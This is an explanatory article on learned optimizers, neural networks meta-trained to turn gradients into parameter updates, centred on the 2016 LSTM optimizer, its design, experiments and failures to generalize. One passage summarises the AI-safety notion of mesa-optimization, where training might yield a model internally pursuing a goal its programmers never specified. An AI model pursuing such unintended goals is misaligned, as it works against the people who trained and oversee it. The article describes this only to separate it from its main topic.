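# Learning to optimize: neural networks that predict parameter updates, and why their rules are hard to interpret

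## What does it mean to learn an optimizer?

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs are good. The optimizer is the rule that turns information about the network's errors into those adjustments. People have mostly written optimizers by hand, as short formulas with a few constants. The best known, Adam, dates from 2014. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a second neural network, which takes the slopes of the first network's error as input and outputs changes to the first network's numbers. Researchers train the second network over many practice runs to make that error fall quickly.

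The idea goes back to the 1980s and took its present form in 2016. Few practitioners use learned optimizers even now. *Celo2* (2026), a paper on one of the newest, attributes this to their frequent failures on tasks unlike those they were trained on and to the large amount of computing needed to train them.

### Losses, gradients and steps

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are written together as θ. *Learning to optimize*, a tutorial on the field by Chen, Liu and Yin (2024), uses the example of a model that sorts images into animals and plants. The model labels a photograph of a fern "plant" with one setting of θ and may label it "animal" with another. The loss, f(θ), is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples with known answers. Training is the search for a θ that makes f(θ) small.

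The gradient, ∇f, is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If the slope is 1, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01, so the parameter should decrease. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. This takes about as much computation as the loss itself, which is a large part of why neural-network training relies on gradients and seldom on anything more elaborate.

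In each training step, the computer draws a small random batch of examples, computes the loss and gradient on that batch, and changes θ slightly. Using a batch keeps the data within the machine's memory, but makes each gradient a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

### Four rules written by hand

An optimizer turns a gradient into a change in θ. The simplest one, gradient descent, subtracts the gradient times a fixed step size α (also called the learning rate) and keeps no information between steps. Other optimizers carry a few numbers from step to step, called the optimizer state. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) describes optimizers in two parts: a formula that updates the state, and a rule that converts the state into a parameter change. The four standard cases follow.

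| Optimizer | State update | Change to θ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | −α ∇f |
| Momentum | h ← βh + ∇f | −α h |
| RMSProp | v ← 0.9v + 0.1(∇f)² | −α ∇f / √(v + ε) |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)∇f and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)(∇f)² | −α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), where m̂ = m / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^t) |

Every rule in the table works coordinatewise, meaning that it updates each parameter separately and keeps separate state for each one. The same formula therefore works for a model of any size. The small constant ε only prevents division by zero, and t is the step number.

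A one-parameter example shows what the state does. Let f(θ) = θ²/2, whose gradient is θ and whose minimum is at 0. Both rules start at θ = 1 with α = 0.1, and momentum uses β = 0.9. On the first step the gradient is 1, momentum's state h goes from 0 to 1, and both rules move θ down by 0.1, to 0.9. On the second step the gradient is 0.9 for both. Gradient descent moves θ by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Momentum updates its state to 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 = 1.8 and moves θ by 0.18, twice as far, because its state still includes the first gradient. This helps when successive gradients agree, but it can also cause overshooting. After five steps gradient descent has only reached 0.59, while momentum has gone slightly past the minimum, to −0.03. On the sixth step momentum moves further away, to −0.26.

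RMSProp's memory is a running average of the squared gradient. The rule divides the gradient by the square root of that average, so parameters with steep slopes take smaller steps relative to their gradients. RMSProp never had a paper of its own. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), Geoff Hinton proposed it in a lecture of his online course.

Adam combines both kinds of memory. Kingma and Ba (2014) recommend α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both running averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t. RMSProp lacks this correction, so in the example with α = 0.1 its first step is 0.1 × 1/√0.1, about 0.32, while Adam's is 0.1. Adam's second step, at θ = 0.9, is just under 0.1, compared with 0.09 for gradient descent and 0.18 for momentum.

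The division also cancels the scale of the gradient. If the loss is multiplied by 100, gradient descent with α = 0.1 moves the parameter from 1 to −9, whereas Adam still moves it by 0.1. Kingma and Ba note that α therefore roughly limits the size of each step, which makes a sensible value easier to guess in advance.

### Putting a network in place of the formula

Gradient descent has one constant to choose, momentum two and Adam four. People usually choose them by trial. To get fair baselines, Maheswaranathan and colleagues picked each optimizer's constants for each test problem from 2,500 random settings. However thorough, such a search only compares versions of a single algorithm. A learned optimizer opens up the algorithm itself:

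θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(∇f(θ(0)), …, ∇f(θ(t)); φ)

Here g is a neural network and φ stands for its weights, usually thousands of them. Storing every past gradient would be wasteful, so Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, gave the network a state h that it updates as it goes:

(g(t), h(t+1)) = m(∇f(θ(t)), h(t); φ)

A learned optimizer has a state and a rule, as in the table. Momentum is the special case in which a person has fixed m in advance.

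Designers choose how much of the optimizer to learn. In the 2016 optimizer, the trained network produces both the memory and the step. Many later designs keep Adam's running averages and train only the last stage, which computes the step. The *Background* page of PyLO, a software library of ready-made learned optimizers, compares this approach with Adam. Adam computes the running averages m and v and divides m by the square root of v. The learned version feeds m, v, the current gradient, the parameter's value and the step count, among other things, into a network of two or three small layers. The network outputs a direction and a magnitude, which combine to form the update.

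What remains is to choose φ, and here the approach departs from the usual practice of deriving a rule from theory. One judges φ by its results. Draw a training problem at random from some collection, let the optimizer work on it for T steps, and score how the loss went. A good φ scores well on average over the collection. In symbols,

choose φ to minimize L(φ) = E_f [ w(1) f(θ(1)) + … + w(T) f(θ(T)) ], where θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t)

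and E_f means the average over problems f. This is one optimization problem inside another. The model on the inside, whose parameters θ the optimizer is changing, is the optimizee, and one training run of it is an inner loop. The outer process, which adjusts φ so that inner loops go well, is meta-training. L is the meta-loss, and the stretch of T steps that it covers is an unroll. In the plainest version φ stays fixed while θ moves; when the unroll ends, φ changes slightly and a new optimizee starts from scratch. Once meta-training is over, φ no longer changes, and anyone can use the result as they would use Adam. The outer process needs an optimizer too, and Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam for it.

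The weights w(t) set how much the loss at each step counts. If only w(T) differs from zero, only the final loss counts. Andrychowicz and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which also rewards early progress. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, use the mean loss over the inner loop and note that scoring the final loss is less common. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) uses the same type of meta-loss for an optimizer with 37,389 learned weights. It sums the loss on held-out data after each update, divided by its value before the unroll began. This division should keep problems with large losses from dominating the total.

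### Why any gain comes from specialization

The smallest possible learned optimizer has a single weight φ and changes θ by −φ∇f, so meta-training it amounts to tuning the step size. Suppose each task is a curve f(θ) = cθ²/2, with θ starting at 1 and an unroll of one step. If every task has c = 1, the best φ is 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. With c = 2, the same φ makes θ alternate between 1 and −1 forever, so it never reaches the minimum. If half the training tasks have c = 1 and half have c = 2, the meta-loss is (1 − φ)²/4 + (1 − 2φ)²/2, which is lowest at φ = 5/9. This value works reasonably well on both kinds of training task, but on a task with c = 4 each step multiplies θ by −11/9, and the loss grows without limit.

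An optimizer that stores its last gradient and its last move can do better than the compromise. On any of these curves, the change in the gradient divided by the move equals c, so from the second step on, the optimizer can calculate c and move by −∇f/c, straight to the minimum. It solves the c = 4 task in two steps, although no such task occurred in training. This works because all the tasks are parabolas, and the same jump could go badly wrong on a loss with another shape.

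Andrychowicz and colleagues argue for specialized optimizers by citing the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that in combinatorial optimization, the search through a finite set of options, no algorithm beats a random strategy when averaged over problems. An algorithm that does well on some problems must do worse on others, so Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that specializing to a subclass of problems is the only way to do better. Hand-designed optimizers are specialized too, and researchers in deep learning, sparse signal recovery and combinatorial problems each favour different ones. With meta-training, the designer specifies the subclass by supplying examples of it instead of stating its mathematical properties.

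The theorem is weaker support for *narrow* specialization than it may seem, because its average includes problems with no structure, which nobody needs to solve. The losses of neural networks are a small and fairly regular part of all possible functions, and Adam does well on a great many of them. So the theorem rules out a universally superior optimizer but doesn't establish how wide a class of problems one optimizer can usefully cover. Chen and colleagues describe in their tutorial when learning an optimizer makes sense. Someone with only one problem should solve it once and store the answer, while someone who must be ready for every problem in a broad class should use the classical algorithm with the best worst-case guarantee. Learning is useful between these extremes, where the problems resemble one another in ways that are hard to write down, and only if the training problems represent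 the ones to come.

### How a network carries memory

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed-size input, returns an output, and keeps no memory of either. A recurrent network also has a hidden state h, which it updates at every step and uses as an input to the next: (output, new h) = m(input, old h; φ). The weights φ are the same at every step, so the network can process a sequence of any length. Chen and colleagues observe that gradient descent fits this description. The current parameters θ are the hidden state, the gradient is the input, and the learning rate α is the only weight.

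Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The training signal has to travel back through all the steps, and at each one it undergoes another multiplication. Multiply by 0.9 a hundred times and about 0.00003 of the signal remains; multiply by 1.1 a hundred times and it has grown nearly 14,000-fold. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases the first of these problems with a separate store, the cell state c. In the now-standard form three gates control it, each a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step from the input and the old hidden state:

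c ← q_f · c + q_i · c̄ and then h ← q_o · tanh(c)

In an LSTM, the forget gate q_f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate q_i sets how much of a new candidate value c̄ is added, and the output gate q_o sets how much of the cell value appears in the hidden state. The function tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023) defines an LSTM's weights as the matrices and offsets used to compute the three gates and the candidate. When the forget gate is near 1, the cell keeps its value almost unchanged over many steps, and the training signal passes back through it almost intact.

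The cell line looks a lot like the optimizer formulas above. With the forget gate at 0.9, the input gate at 1 and the candidate equal to the gradient, it becomes c ← 0.9c + ∇f, which is momentum's state. (The candidate also passes through tanh, so the match is good only for small gradients.) *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) shows that the line becomes gradient descent when the cell holds θ, the forget gate is 1, the input gate is α and the candidate is −∇f. Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle used this resemblance in 2017 to build a learner that keeps the model's weights in the LSTM's cell. In the optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues, θ stays outside the cell, which holds only what the network has computed from past gradients. Since the gates can change from one step to the next, the length of the cell's memory can also change, unlike that of fixed momentum.

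### From 1987 to 2016

A short history in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) begins with Schmidhuber, who in 1987 proposed algorithms that improve their own way of learning. He later worked on networks that modify their own weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this perhaps the most general approach, and say its generality makes the learning rules very hard to train. In 1990 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took a much more modest approach, learning the few parameters of a simple formula for changing a network's connections. Thomas Runarsson and Magnus Jonsson replaced that formula with a neural network in 2000.

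The step closest to current practice came in 2001, when Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained recurrent networks by gradient descent to do the learning themselves. Bosc (2016), in *Learning to Learn Neural Networks*, describes the result as a network that learns the coefficients of quadratic functions. The procedure is easiest to see in a later, roughly similar experiment from *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019). Each 20-step episode uses a new unknown function. At every step the LSTM receives an input and the correct answer to the previous one, and has to predict the next answer. Its weights do not change during the episode, so it has to store whatever it learns about the function in its state. The LSTM is both the learner and the model, so there is no separate optimizee.

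Two groups separated these roles in 2016. Andrychowicz and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used an LSTM to turn another model's gradients into updates, and trained it by backpropagation through the unroll. In *Learning to Optimize* (2016), Li and Malik at Berkeley treated the problem as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions lead to the lowest total cost. The action is the change to θ, and the cost at each step is the current loss. Summing these costs over a run gives the meta-loss above with every weight equal to 1. Their network had a single hidden layer of 50 units and no recurrent state. Its inputs were the gradients of the last 25 steps and the recent changes in the loss.

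In one experiment, Li and Malik trained their optimizer on 90 small logistic-regression problems, each with four parameters, and tested it on 100 new ones. The learned rule beat gradient descent, momentum and conjugate gradient at almost every iteration. L-BFGS, a classical method that builds up an estimate of the loss's curvature, reached slightly better final solutions. L-BFGS and conjugate gradient diverged or oscillated on 6% of the test problems. Li and Malik left these problems out of the averages, which slightly favors the classical methods. The results show that the method works, but problems this small don't show much about training real networks.

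The follow-up paper, *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017), says that Andrychowicz and colleagues sought a good optimizer for one particular task, while Li and Malik sought one that would not depend on the task. The results differed less than these aims suggest. Li and Malik's test problems in 2016 came from the same random generator as their training problems, while Andrychowicz and colleagues did try their optimizer on networks of other shapes, with mixed success.

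### Two other uses of the words

"Learning to optimize" covers more than training neural networks. The survey *Learning to Optimize* (Chen, Chen et al., 2021) includes learned methods for combinatorial problems and for convex problems, where any local minimum is the global one. Many of these methods start from a classical algorithm and train only some of its parts. On compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from few measurements, such hybrids needed about a tenth as many iterations as classical solvers on new problems of the kind they were trained on. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses the phrase more broadly, for any model that predicts solutions to problems people solve repeatedly. Some of these models go directly from a description of the problem to an answer, without iterating. In one example, based on a model of handwritten digits, a network takes 0.4 milliseconds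 to produce solutions that take 8 seconds to compute from scratch. A learned optimizer of the kind described above still takes thousands of steps and needs a new gradient at each one.

"Learned optimization" has a separate meaning in writing about AI safety, which comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. They worry that ordinary training, on a task unrelated to optimization, might produce a model that searches in this way for a goal its programmers never specified. They call this mesa-optimization, from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of the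 "meta" in meta-optimization.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" mentions trained update rules mainly to set them aside, and cites the 2016 LSTM optimizer as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. A learned optimizer follows the gradients of whatever loss the user chooses, whereas a mesa-optimizer's objective forms inside the model during training and may not match the training loss.

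## How does the LSTM optimizer turn gradients into updates?

The LSTM optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues takes the gradient of a single parameter and returns a change to that parameter. Updating a model with 16,000 parameters therefore requires running the LSTM 16,000 times at every training step. All the runs share the same weights φ, but each parameter has its own state.

### Why it handles one parameter at a time

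A more obvious design, a single network that takes in all the gradients and returns all the changes together, would be too large. For example, one model in the 2016 experiments classifies images of handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, which makes 784 × 20 + 20 + 20 × 10 + 10 = 15,910 parameters. If an LSTM had one hidden unit for each parameter, its three gates and its candidate value would each need a matrix connecting 15,910 gradients and 15,910 old hidden values to 15,910 units. The four matrices together would hold 4 × 31,820 × 15,910 weights, or about two billion.

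Giving the LSTM fewer hidden units would make its matrices smaller, but it would then have to summarize the gradient history of the whole model in a short list of numbers. Whatever its size, such an LSTM would also fit only models with exactly 15,910 parameters, so adding a single hidden unit to the digit classifier would make the LSTM's matrices the wrong shape.

Andrychowicz and colleagues instead made the optimizer coordinatewise, like RMSProp and Adam. For each parameter i, the LSTM m computes

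(g_i, new h_i) = m(∇f_i, h_i; φ)

where ∇f_i is that parameter's gradient, h_i its state and g_i its change. *Meta Hamiltonian Learning* (2021), a physics paper that reuses the design, describes the complete optimizer as n such LSTMs side by side, one for each of n parameters. Because they share φ, the number of weights to learn does not depend on n.

The result also doesn't depend on the order in which the parameters are listed. This suits neural networks, because renumbering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the function the network computes. An optimizer that took all the gradients at once would have to learn this symmetry from examples.

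Because the LSTM's weights are shared, two parameters with identical gradient histories always get identical updates, even if one is in the model's first layer and the other in its last. If their histories differ, they usually get different updates even when their current gradients are the same, because their LSTM states differ.

### One step, from gradient to new state

Take a parameter whose value is 0.5 and whose current gradient is 0.01. Before the LSTM receives this gradient, a fixed formula converts it into two numbers. The reason is that gradients in different layers of a model can differ enormously in size, and neural networks tend to disregard small variations in their inputs. Fed in directly, 0.01 and 0.0001 would both look much like zero. Andrychowicz and colleagues replace the gradient ∇ with

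- (log|∇| / p, sgn(∇)) if |∇| ≥ e^(−p)
- (−1, e^p ∇) otherwise

Here log is the natural logarithm, sgn(∇) is 1 for a positive gradient and −1 for a negative one, and p sets how small a gradient has to be before it starts to fade out. All their experiments with the formula use p = 10, so the cutoff is e^(−10), about 0.000045.

The gradient 0.01 lies above the cutoff and its logarithm is −4.61, so the LSTM receives (−0.46, 1). A gradient of 0.0001 becomes (−0.92, 1), which is easy to tell apart from the first pair. A gradient of 0.000001 lies below the cutoff and becomes (−1, 22,026 × 0.000001), or (−1, 0.022).

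The second case is needed because log|∇| goes to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero. Below the cutoff, the first number stays at −1, while the second encodes the gradient's sign and size and shrinks smoothly towards zero. At the cutoff, both cases give −1 followed by the sign, so the input doesn't jump there. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that multiplying all the gradients by a suitable constant also worked, but that the formula was more robust and gave slightly better results on some problems.

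The formula compresses the scale of the gradients but doesn't remove it. If the loss is multiplied by 100, the gradient of 0.01 becomes 1, and the LSTM receives (0, 1) instead of (−0.46, 1). Adam's step would stay the same, but the LSTM's response to the changed input depends entirely on φ.

The pair (−0.46, 1) enters the first of two LSTM layers, each with 20 units. The layer computes three gates and a candidate for each unit from this pair and its own 20 old hidden values. It uses these to compute 20 new cell values and, from them, 20 new hidden values. The second layer does the same with the first layer's 20 new hidden values and its own 20 old ones. The output is a single number, a weighted sum of the second layer's 20 new hidden values.

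This output also needs rescaling, since useful parameter changes are often much smaller than a neural network's usual outputs. For the digit classifier, Andrychowicz and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1. For example, if the weighted sum is −0.03, the update g is −0.003 and the parameter moves from 0.5 to 0.497. The computer stores the new hidden and cell values of both layers. After updating every parameter this way, it draws the next batch and computes new gradients.

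Suppose the parameter's next gradient is again 0.01. The LSTM receives the same pair, but its state has changed, so the parameter may move by a different amount. This lets the optimizer build up speed, as momentum does, or take smaller steps as training goes on. The update formula doesn't guarantee either behavior, or even that the parameter moves downhill. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, whereas this optimizer computes θ + g, where the sign of g depends on the LSTM's weights. Meta-training has to find weights for which a positive gradient usually leads to a negative change.

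### Eighty stored numbers per parameter

The optimizer has few weights. In the standard form of the LSTM, a layer with 20 units and k inputs has 4 × 20 × (k + 20 + 1) weights, because it has four matrices, each with 20 rows and one column for each input, each previous hidden value and an offset.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First LSTM layer (2 inputs) | 4 × 20 × 23 | 1,840 |
| Second LSTM layer (20 inputs) | 4 × 20 × 41 | 3,280 |
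| Weighted sum at the end | 20 + 1 | 21 |
| Total | | 5,141 |

These weights take up almost no memory, because the optimizer needs only one copy of them. The state is much larger, since every parameter has its own. Each unit has a hidden value and a cell value, so the state is 2 layers × 20 units × 2 values = 80 numbers per parameter, while Adam stores two. For the digit classifier, that means about 1.27 million numbers against Adam's 32,000, which is still small. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 23.5 million parameters, so the LSTM's state would take 7.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 0.19 for Adam. For a model with a billion parameters, the LSTM's state would take 320 gigabytes and Adam's would take 8.

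Meta-training needs much more memory, because backpropagation through an unroll requires the intermediate values of every step. A referee for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, estimated this at about 160 numbers per parameter per step in a report the conference has put online. A 20-step unroll then takes 3,200 numbers per parameter, or about 300 gigabytes for ResNet-50. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) say memory is the reason LSTM optimizers that worked on small models failed to scale to models of that size.

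The LSTM is also slow. It performs about 5,000 multiplications per parameter at each step. In a fully connected model, computing the gradient takes two or three multiplications per weight for each example, or fewer than 400 for a batch of 128. By this count, the optimizer does more than ten times as much arithmetic as the gradient computation. The ratio is lower for larger batches, because the optimizer's work stays the same, and for convolutional networks, which use each weight at many positions in an image and so need more arithmetic to compute its gradient. The plots in the 2016 paper measure training in steps, so they don't show this extra computation.

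Andrychowicz and colleagues named memory as a direction for future work, and later designs use much less of it. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) reduced the recurrent state to 10 numbers per parameter. The optimizer in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) stores four running averages per parameter and has no recurrent network. VeLO (2022) has one LSTM for each weight matrix instead of one for each weight, and *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) measured its state at four times the size of the model. Even the two numbers per parameter that Adam stores are now a burden, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes optimizer memory as one of the central bottlenecks in training large language models.

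### What a coordinatewise rule misses

The best move for one parameter often depends on the others. For example, the function f(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 + 0.9 θ₁θ₂ has its minimum at (0, 0) and its gradient is (θ₁ + 0.9θ₂, θ₂ + 0.9θ₁). The gradient is (0.1, −0.1) at the point (1, −1) and (0.1, 0.1) at (0.053, 0.053). θ₁ has the same gradient at both points, but to reach the minimum it has to move by −1 from the first and by only −0.053 from the second. A coordinatewise optimizer that starts at either point must make the same first move for θ₁, because the gradients differ only in θ₂'s component, which it does not use to update θ₁. Later gradients will give it some indirect information about which move is needed.

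Adam has the same limitation and works well all the same. Andrychowicz and colleagues nevertheless tried two ways of letting the LSTMs exchange information.

The simpler one uses global averaging cells. Five of the 20 units in each layer work as usual, except that the optimizer averages their outputs over all parameters at every step and passes on the averages in place of the individual values. In the example above, the average of the two gradients would be 0 at the first point and 0.1 at the second, which is enough to distinguish them. In a model with thousands of parameters, a few averages can't convey much about any particular pair, but they can convey facts about the whole model. One is the overall length of the gradient, which is used in gradient clipping to shrink every component by the same factor when the length exceeds a limit. If each LSTM computes the square of its own gradient,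 the length can be calculated from the average of the squares, and each LSTM can then scale down its own update. Reordering the parameters doesn't change the averages, so the optimizer still treats all orderings alike.

The more ambitious extension follows BFGS (Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a classical method that maintains a matrix M, with a row and a column for every parameter, and moves by −M∇f. It adjusts M after each step so that M approaches the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For the function above, the ideal M has 5.26 on the diagonal and −4.74 off it. With this M, a gradient of (0.1, −0.1) gives the update (−1, 1) and a gradient of (0.1, 0.1) gives (−0.053, −0.053), and both updates lead exactly to the minimum.

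Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the matrix M but let the LSTMs learn how to use it. At every step, each parameter's LSTM outputs one number, and these numbers form a vector r. The optimizer multiplies M by r and gives each LSTM its own entry of the result as an extra input at the next step. To change M, the LSTMs output two more vectors, a and b, and the optimizer adds a_i b_j to the entry in row i and column j. Each step has one such read and three such writes. The paper calls this optimizer NTM-BFGS, after the Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 network with an external memory.

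With two global averaging cells, this design can reproduce BFGS exactly for some setting of its weights, provided that the LSTMs can compute any function of their own inputs. One NIPS referee objected that L-BFGS, a version that uses less memory, relies on very specific updates, and that there is a huge gap between these and the general use of past gradients. Meta-training would have to find those updates among everything else the network can compute. The matrix is also large, with 100 entries for ten parameters and 253 million for the digit classifier, so on larger problems Andrychowicz and colleagues stored only the most recent vectors a and b.

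### Four experiments

All the experiments compared learned optimizers with gradient descent on random batches (SGD) and with RMSProp, Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and Rprop, which adapt the step size of each parameter. For each of these rules on each problem, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried 30 learning rates, starting at 0.000001 and doubling up to about 537, and reported the one with the best final error. They left other constants, such as Adam's β₁ and β₂, at their defaults. During meta-training, they regularly froze the learned optimizer, scored it on validation problems and kept the best version, which they tested on new problems.

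Tuning only the learning rate of the hand-designed optimizers was a reasonable effort for 2016, but it probably made the learned optimizer look better by comparison. Metz, Freeman and colleagues found that trying 1,000 random settings of eight constants in a variant of Adam worked much better than searching over the learning rate alone.

The simplest problems were quadratic functions of the form f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², the squared distance between Wθ and y. Here θ has ten parameters, and W (a 10 × 10 matrix) and y (ten numbers) are random. Each problem had a new W and therefore a new curvature. Each optimizer ran for 100 steps, and meta-training adjusted φ every 20 steps (truncated backpropagation). The LSTM beat all the hand-designed rules by a wide margin, without any rescaling of its inputs or outputs. Global averaging cells and external memory each improved the results further. One would expect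 communication between parameters to help here, since they interact strongly in these functions.

In the second set of problems, the optimizer trained the 15,910-parameter digit classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. The classifier's hidden units apply the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Runs differed only in the starting values of θ and the random batches of 128 images, so the optimizer practised on nearly the same task each time. Over 100 steps, Adam did best among the hand-designed rules, and the LSTM beat it by a large margin. In *Learning Gradient Descent*, Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) rebuilt the LSTM optimizer and got a similar result, with an average final loss of 0.24 compared with 0.31 for Adam.

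Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the LSTM for 200 steps, although they had trained it only on runs of 100. It still outperformed the other optimizers, even though they had retuned those for the longer run. The two extensions made little difference on this problem, and the paper's conclusion reports a benefit from the external memory only on the quadratics. Noisy gradients may explain this, since they make estimates of curvature unreliable, but the paper does not test that explanation.

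For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the model had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 32 units. A single set of LSTM weights for the whole model did not work well enough, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to differences between the two kinds of layer. They therefore trained one LSTM for the convolutional parameters and another for the fully connected ones. Together, the two LSTMs reduced the loss much faster than the standard optimizers and reached the same final value. They also worked when the model trained on images not used in meta-training.

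The fix departs a little from the original idea because the designer has to sort the parameters into types and give each type its own rule. Adam uses the same formula for both kinds of layer.

In the last experiment, the parameters θ were the pixel values of an image instead of the weights of a neural network. The experiment used Neural Art, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2015 to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. The technique adjusts the pixels until the image matches the content of the photograph and the style of the painting, and a third term in the loss keeps the image smooth. A 64 × 64 image with three colour channels has 12,288 parameters.

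Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained on one painting and 1,800 photographs, with runs of 128 steps and unrolls of 32. On 100 new photographs, the LSTM beat all the standard optimizers. It still performed very well when they changed the painting and doubled the resolution to 128 × 128, which gives 49,152 parameters. Every parameter has its own copy of the LSTM, so the optimizer could handle four times as many parameters without any changes. The new parameters were also the same kind as in meta-training, colour values of pixels under the same type of loss.

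A NIPS referee thought the method most promising for cases like this one, where someone has to solve the same problem thousands of times, and found the experiment on training a neural network the least convincing. Another complained that the rescaling differed between experiments. The quadratics used none, MNIST used the logarithmic formula and the factor of 0.1, and Neural Art used the formula alone. The referee wrote that choosing the rescaling by hand for each problem conflicts with the paper's aim of removing handcrafting. A third pointed out that the paper never showed that learning an optimizer takes less work than tuning an ordinary one.

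### Where the learned rule broke down

In the digit experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues took the LSTM trained on the classifier with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units and applied it, unchanged, to three other classifiers. It still beat the retuned standard optimizers on a wider classifier with 40 hidden units and on a deeper one with two hidden layers. It failed on the third, which had the original shape but replaced the sigmoid with the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

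Lv and colleagues repeated the test with more functions. Their numbers are final losses on the digit classifier from 100 runs.

| Function in the hidden units | Adam | 2016 LSTM optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, as in meta-training | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| ELU, like ReLU but levelling off smoothly at −1 | 0.26 | 13.51 |

A classifier that gives each of the ten digits the same probability has a loss of about 2.3, so the ReLU model still learned something when the LSTM trained it, while the ELU model ended up far worse than if it had never been trained. Adam did slightly better with ReLU and ELU than with the sigmoid, so the new tasks weren't any harder. Wichrowska and colleagues, a team that included four of the 2016 paper's authors, also found that the LSTM optimizer failed to transfer to either fully connected or convolutional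 ReLU networks.

Andrychowicz and colleagues say only that ReLU changes the dynamics of learning too much for the LSTM optimizer to generalize. Lv and colleagues give a more specific explanation. Adam and RMSProp cancel the scale of the gradients, but the LSTM optimizer receives their absolute size. If its training problems are all alike, it can memorize the step size that suits them, which can then work badly on a loss with a different scale.

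The change from sigmoid to ReLU fits this account. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, while ReLU's is 1 wherever the unit is active. For the same output error, first-layer gradients through active units are therefore at least four times as large with ReLU. The curvature depends roughly on the square of the slope, so it is about 16 times as large or more, and a step that suits the sigmoid network can easily overshoot. The wider and deeper classifiers still use sigmoid hidden units, so each parameter's gradients probably look much as they did when the optimizer was trained.

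Lv and colleagues tested their explanation by multiplying each parameter of the practice problems by a random factor, so that no single step size could suit them all. On the ReLU classifier, this helped more than any other change they made. Combined with inputs rescaled by Adam's running averages, it brought the loss down to 0.27, just below Adam's 0.28. This is good evidence that much of the failure came from a memorized scale, but scale may not be the whole cause, because the random factors also make the practice problems more varied in general.

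The optimizer also did poorly on much longer runs. A NIPS referee had asked why the runs were so short, since 100 steps with batches of 128 cover only about a fifth of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The 200-step test suggested that the optimizer would cope with longer runs. But when Lv and colleagues ran their copy for 10,000 steps on the sigmoid classifier, the task it was trained on, the loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and then rose dramatically.

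## How is a learned optimizer trained, and why is training it hard?

Meta-training uses gradient descent to update φ, the parameters of the learned optimizer, rather than θ, the parameters of the network it trains. Each update of φ requires its own stretch of ordinary training, which is used to calculate how a small change in φ would have changed the losses.

1. Pick a task, here new starting values for θ.
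2. Let the LSTM train the classifier for 20 steps, and store every intermediate value.
3. Add up the losses of those steps, each multiplied by its weight w(t).
4. Backpropagate from this sum through all 20 steps to φ. The result is the meta-gradient, one slope for each of the optimizer's weights.
5. Let Adam change φ a little, then continue the same run for another 20 steps. After 100 steps, return to the first instruction.

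Most of the difficulty comes from the fourth instruction. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is the sum over steps of w(t) ∇f(θ(t)) · dθ(t)/dφ, where dθ(t)/dφ measures how much θ(t) would change if φ changed slightly. A change in φ affects θ(t) in three ways. It changes the network's output directly, it changes the state h, and it changes earlier values of θ, so the network receives different gradients from then on.

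### The 2016 shortcut

Calculating how much a gradient changes when θ changes requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided them by treating each gradient as an input that does not depend on φ. Backpropagation then follows only φ's direct effect on the optimizer's output and its effect through h.

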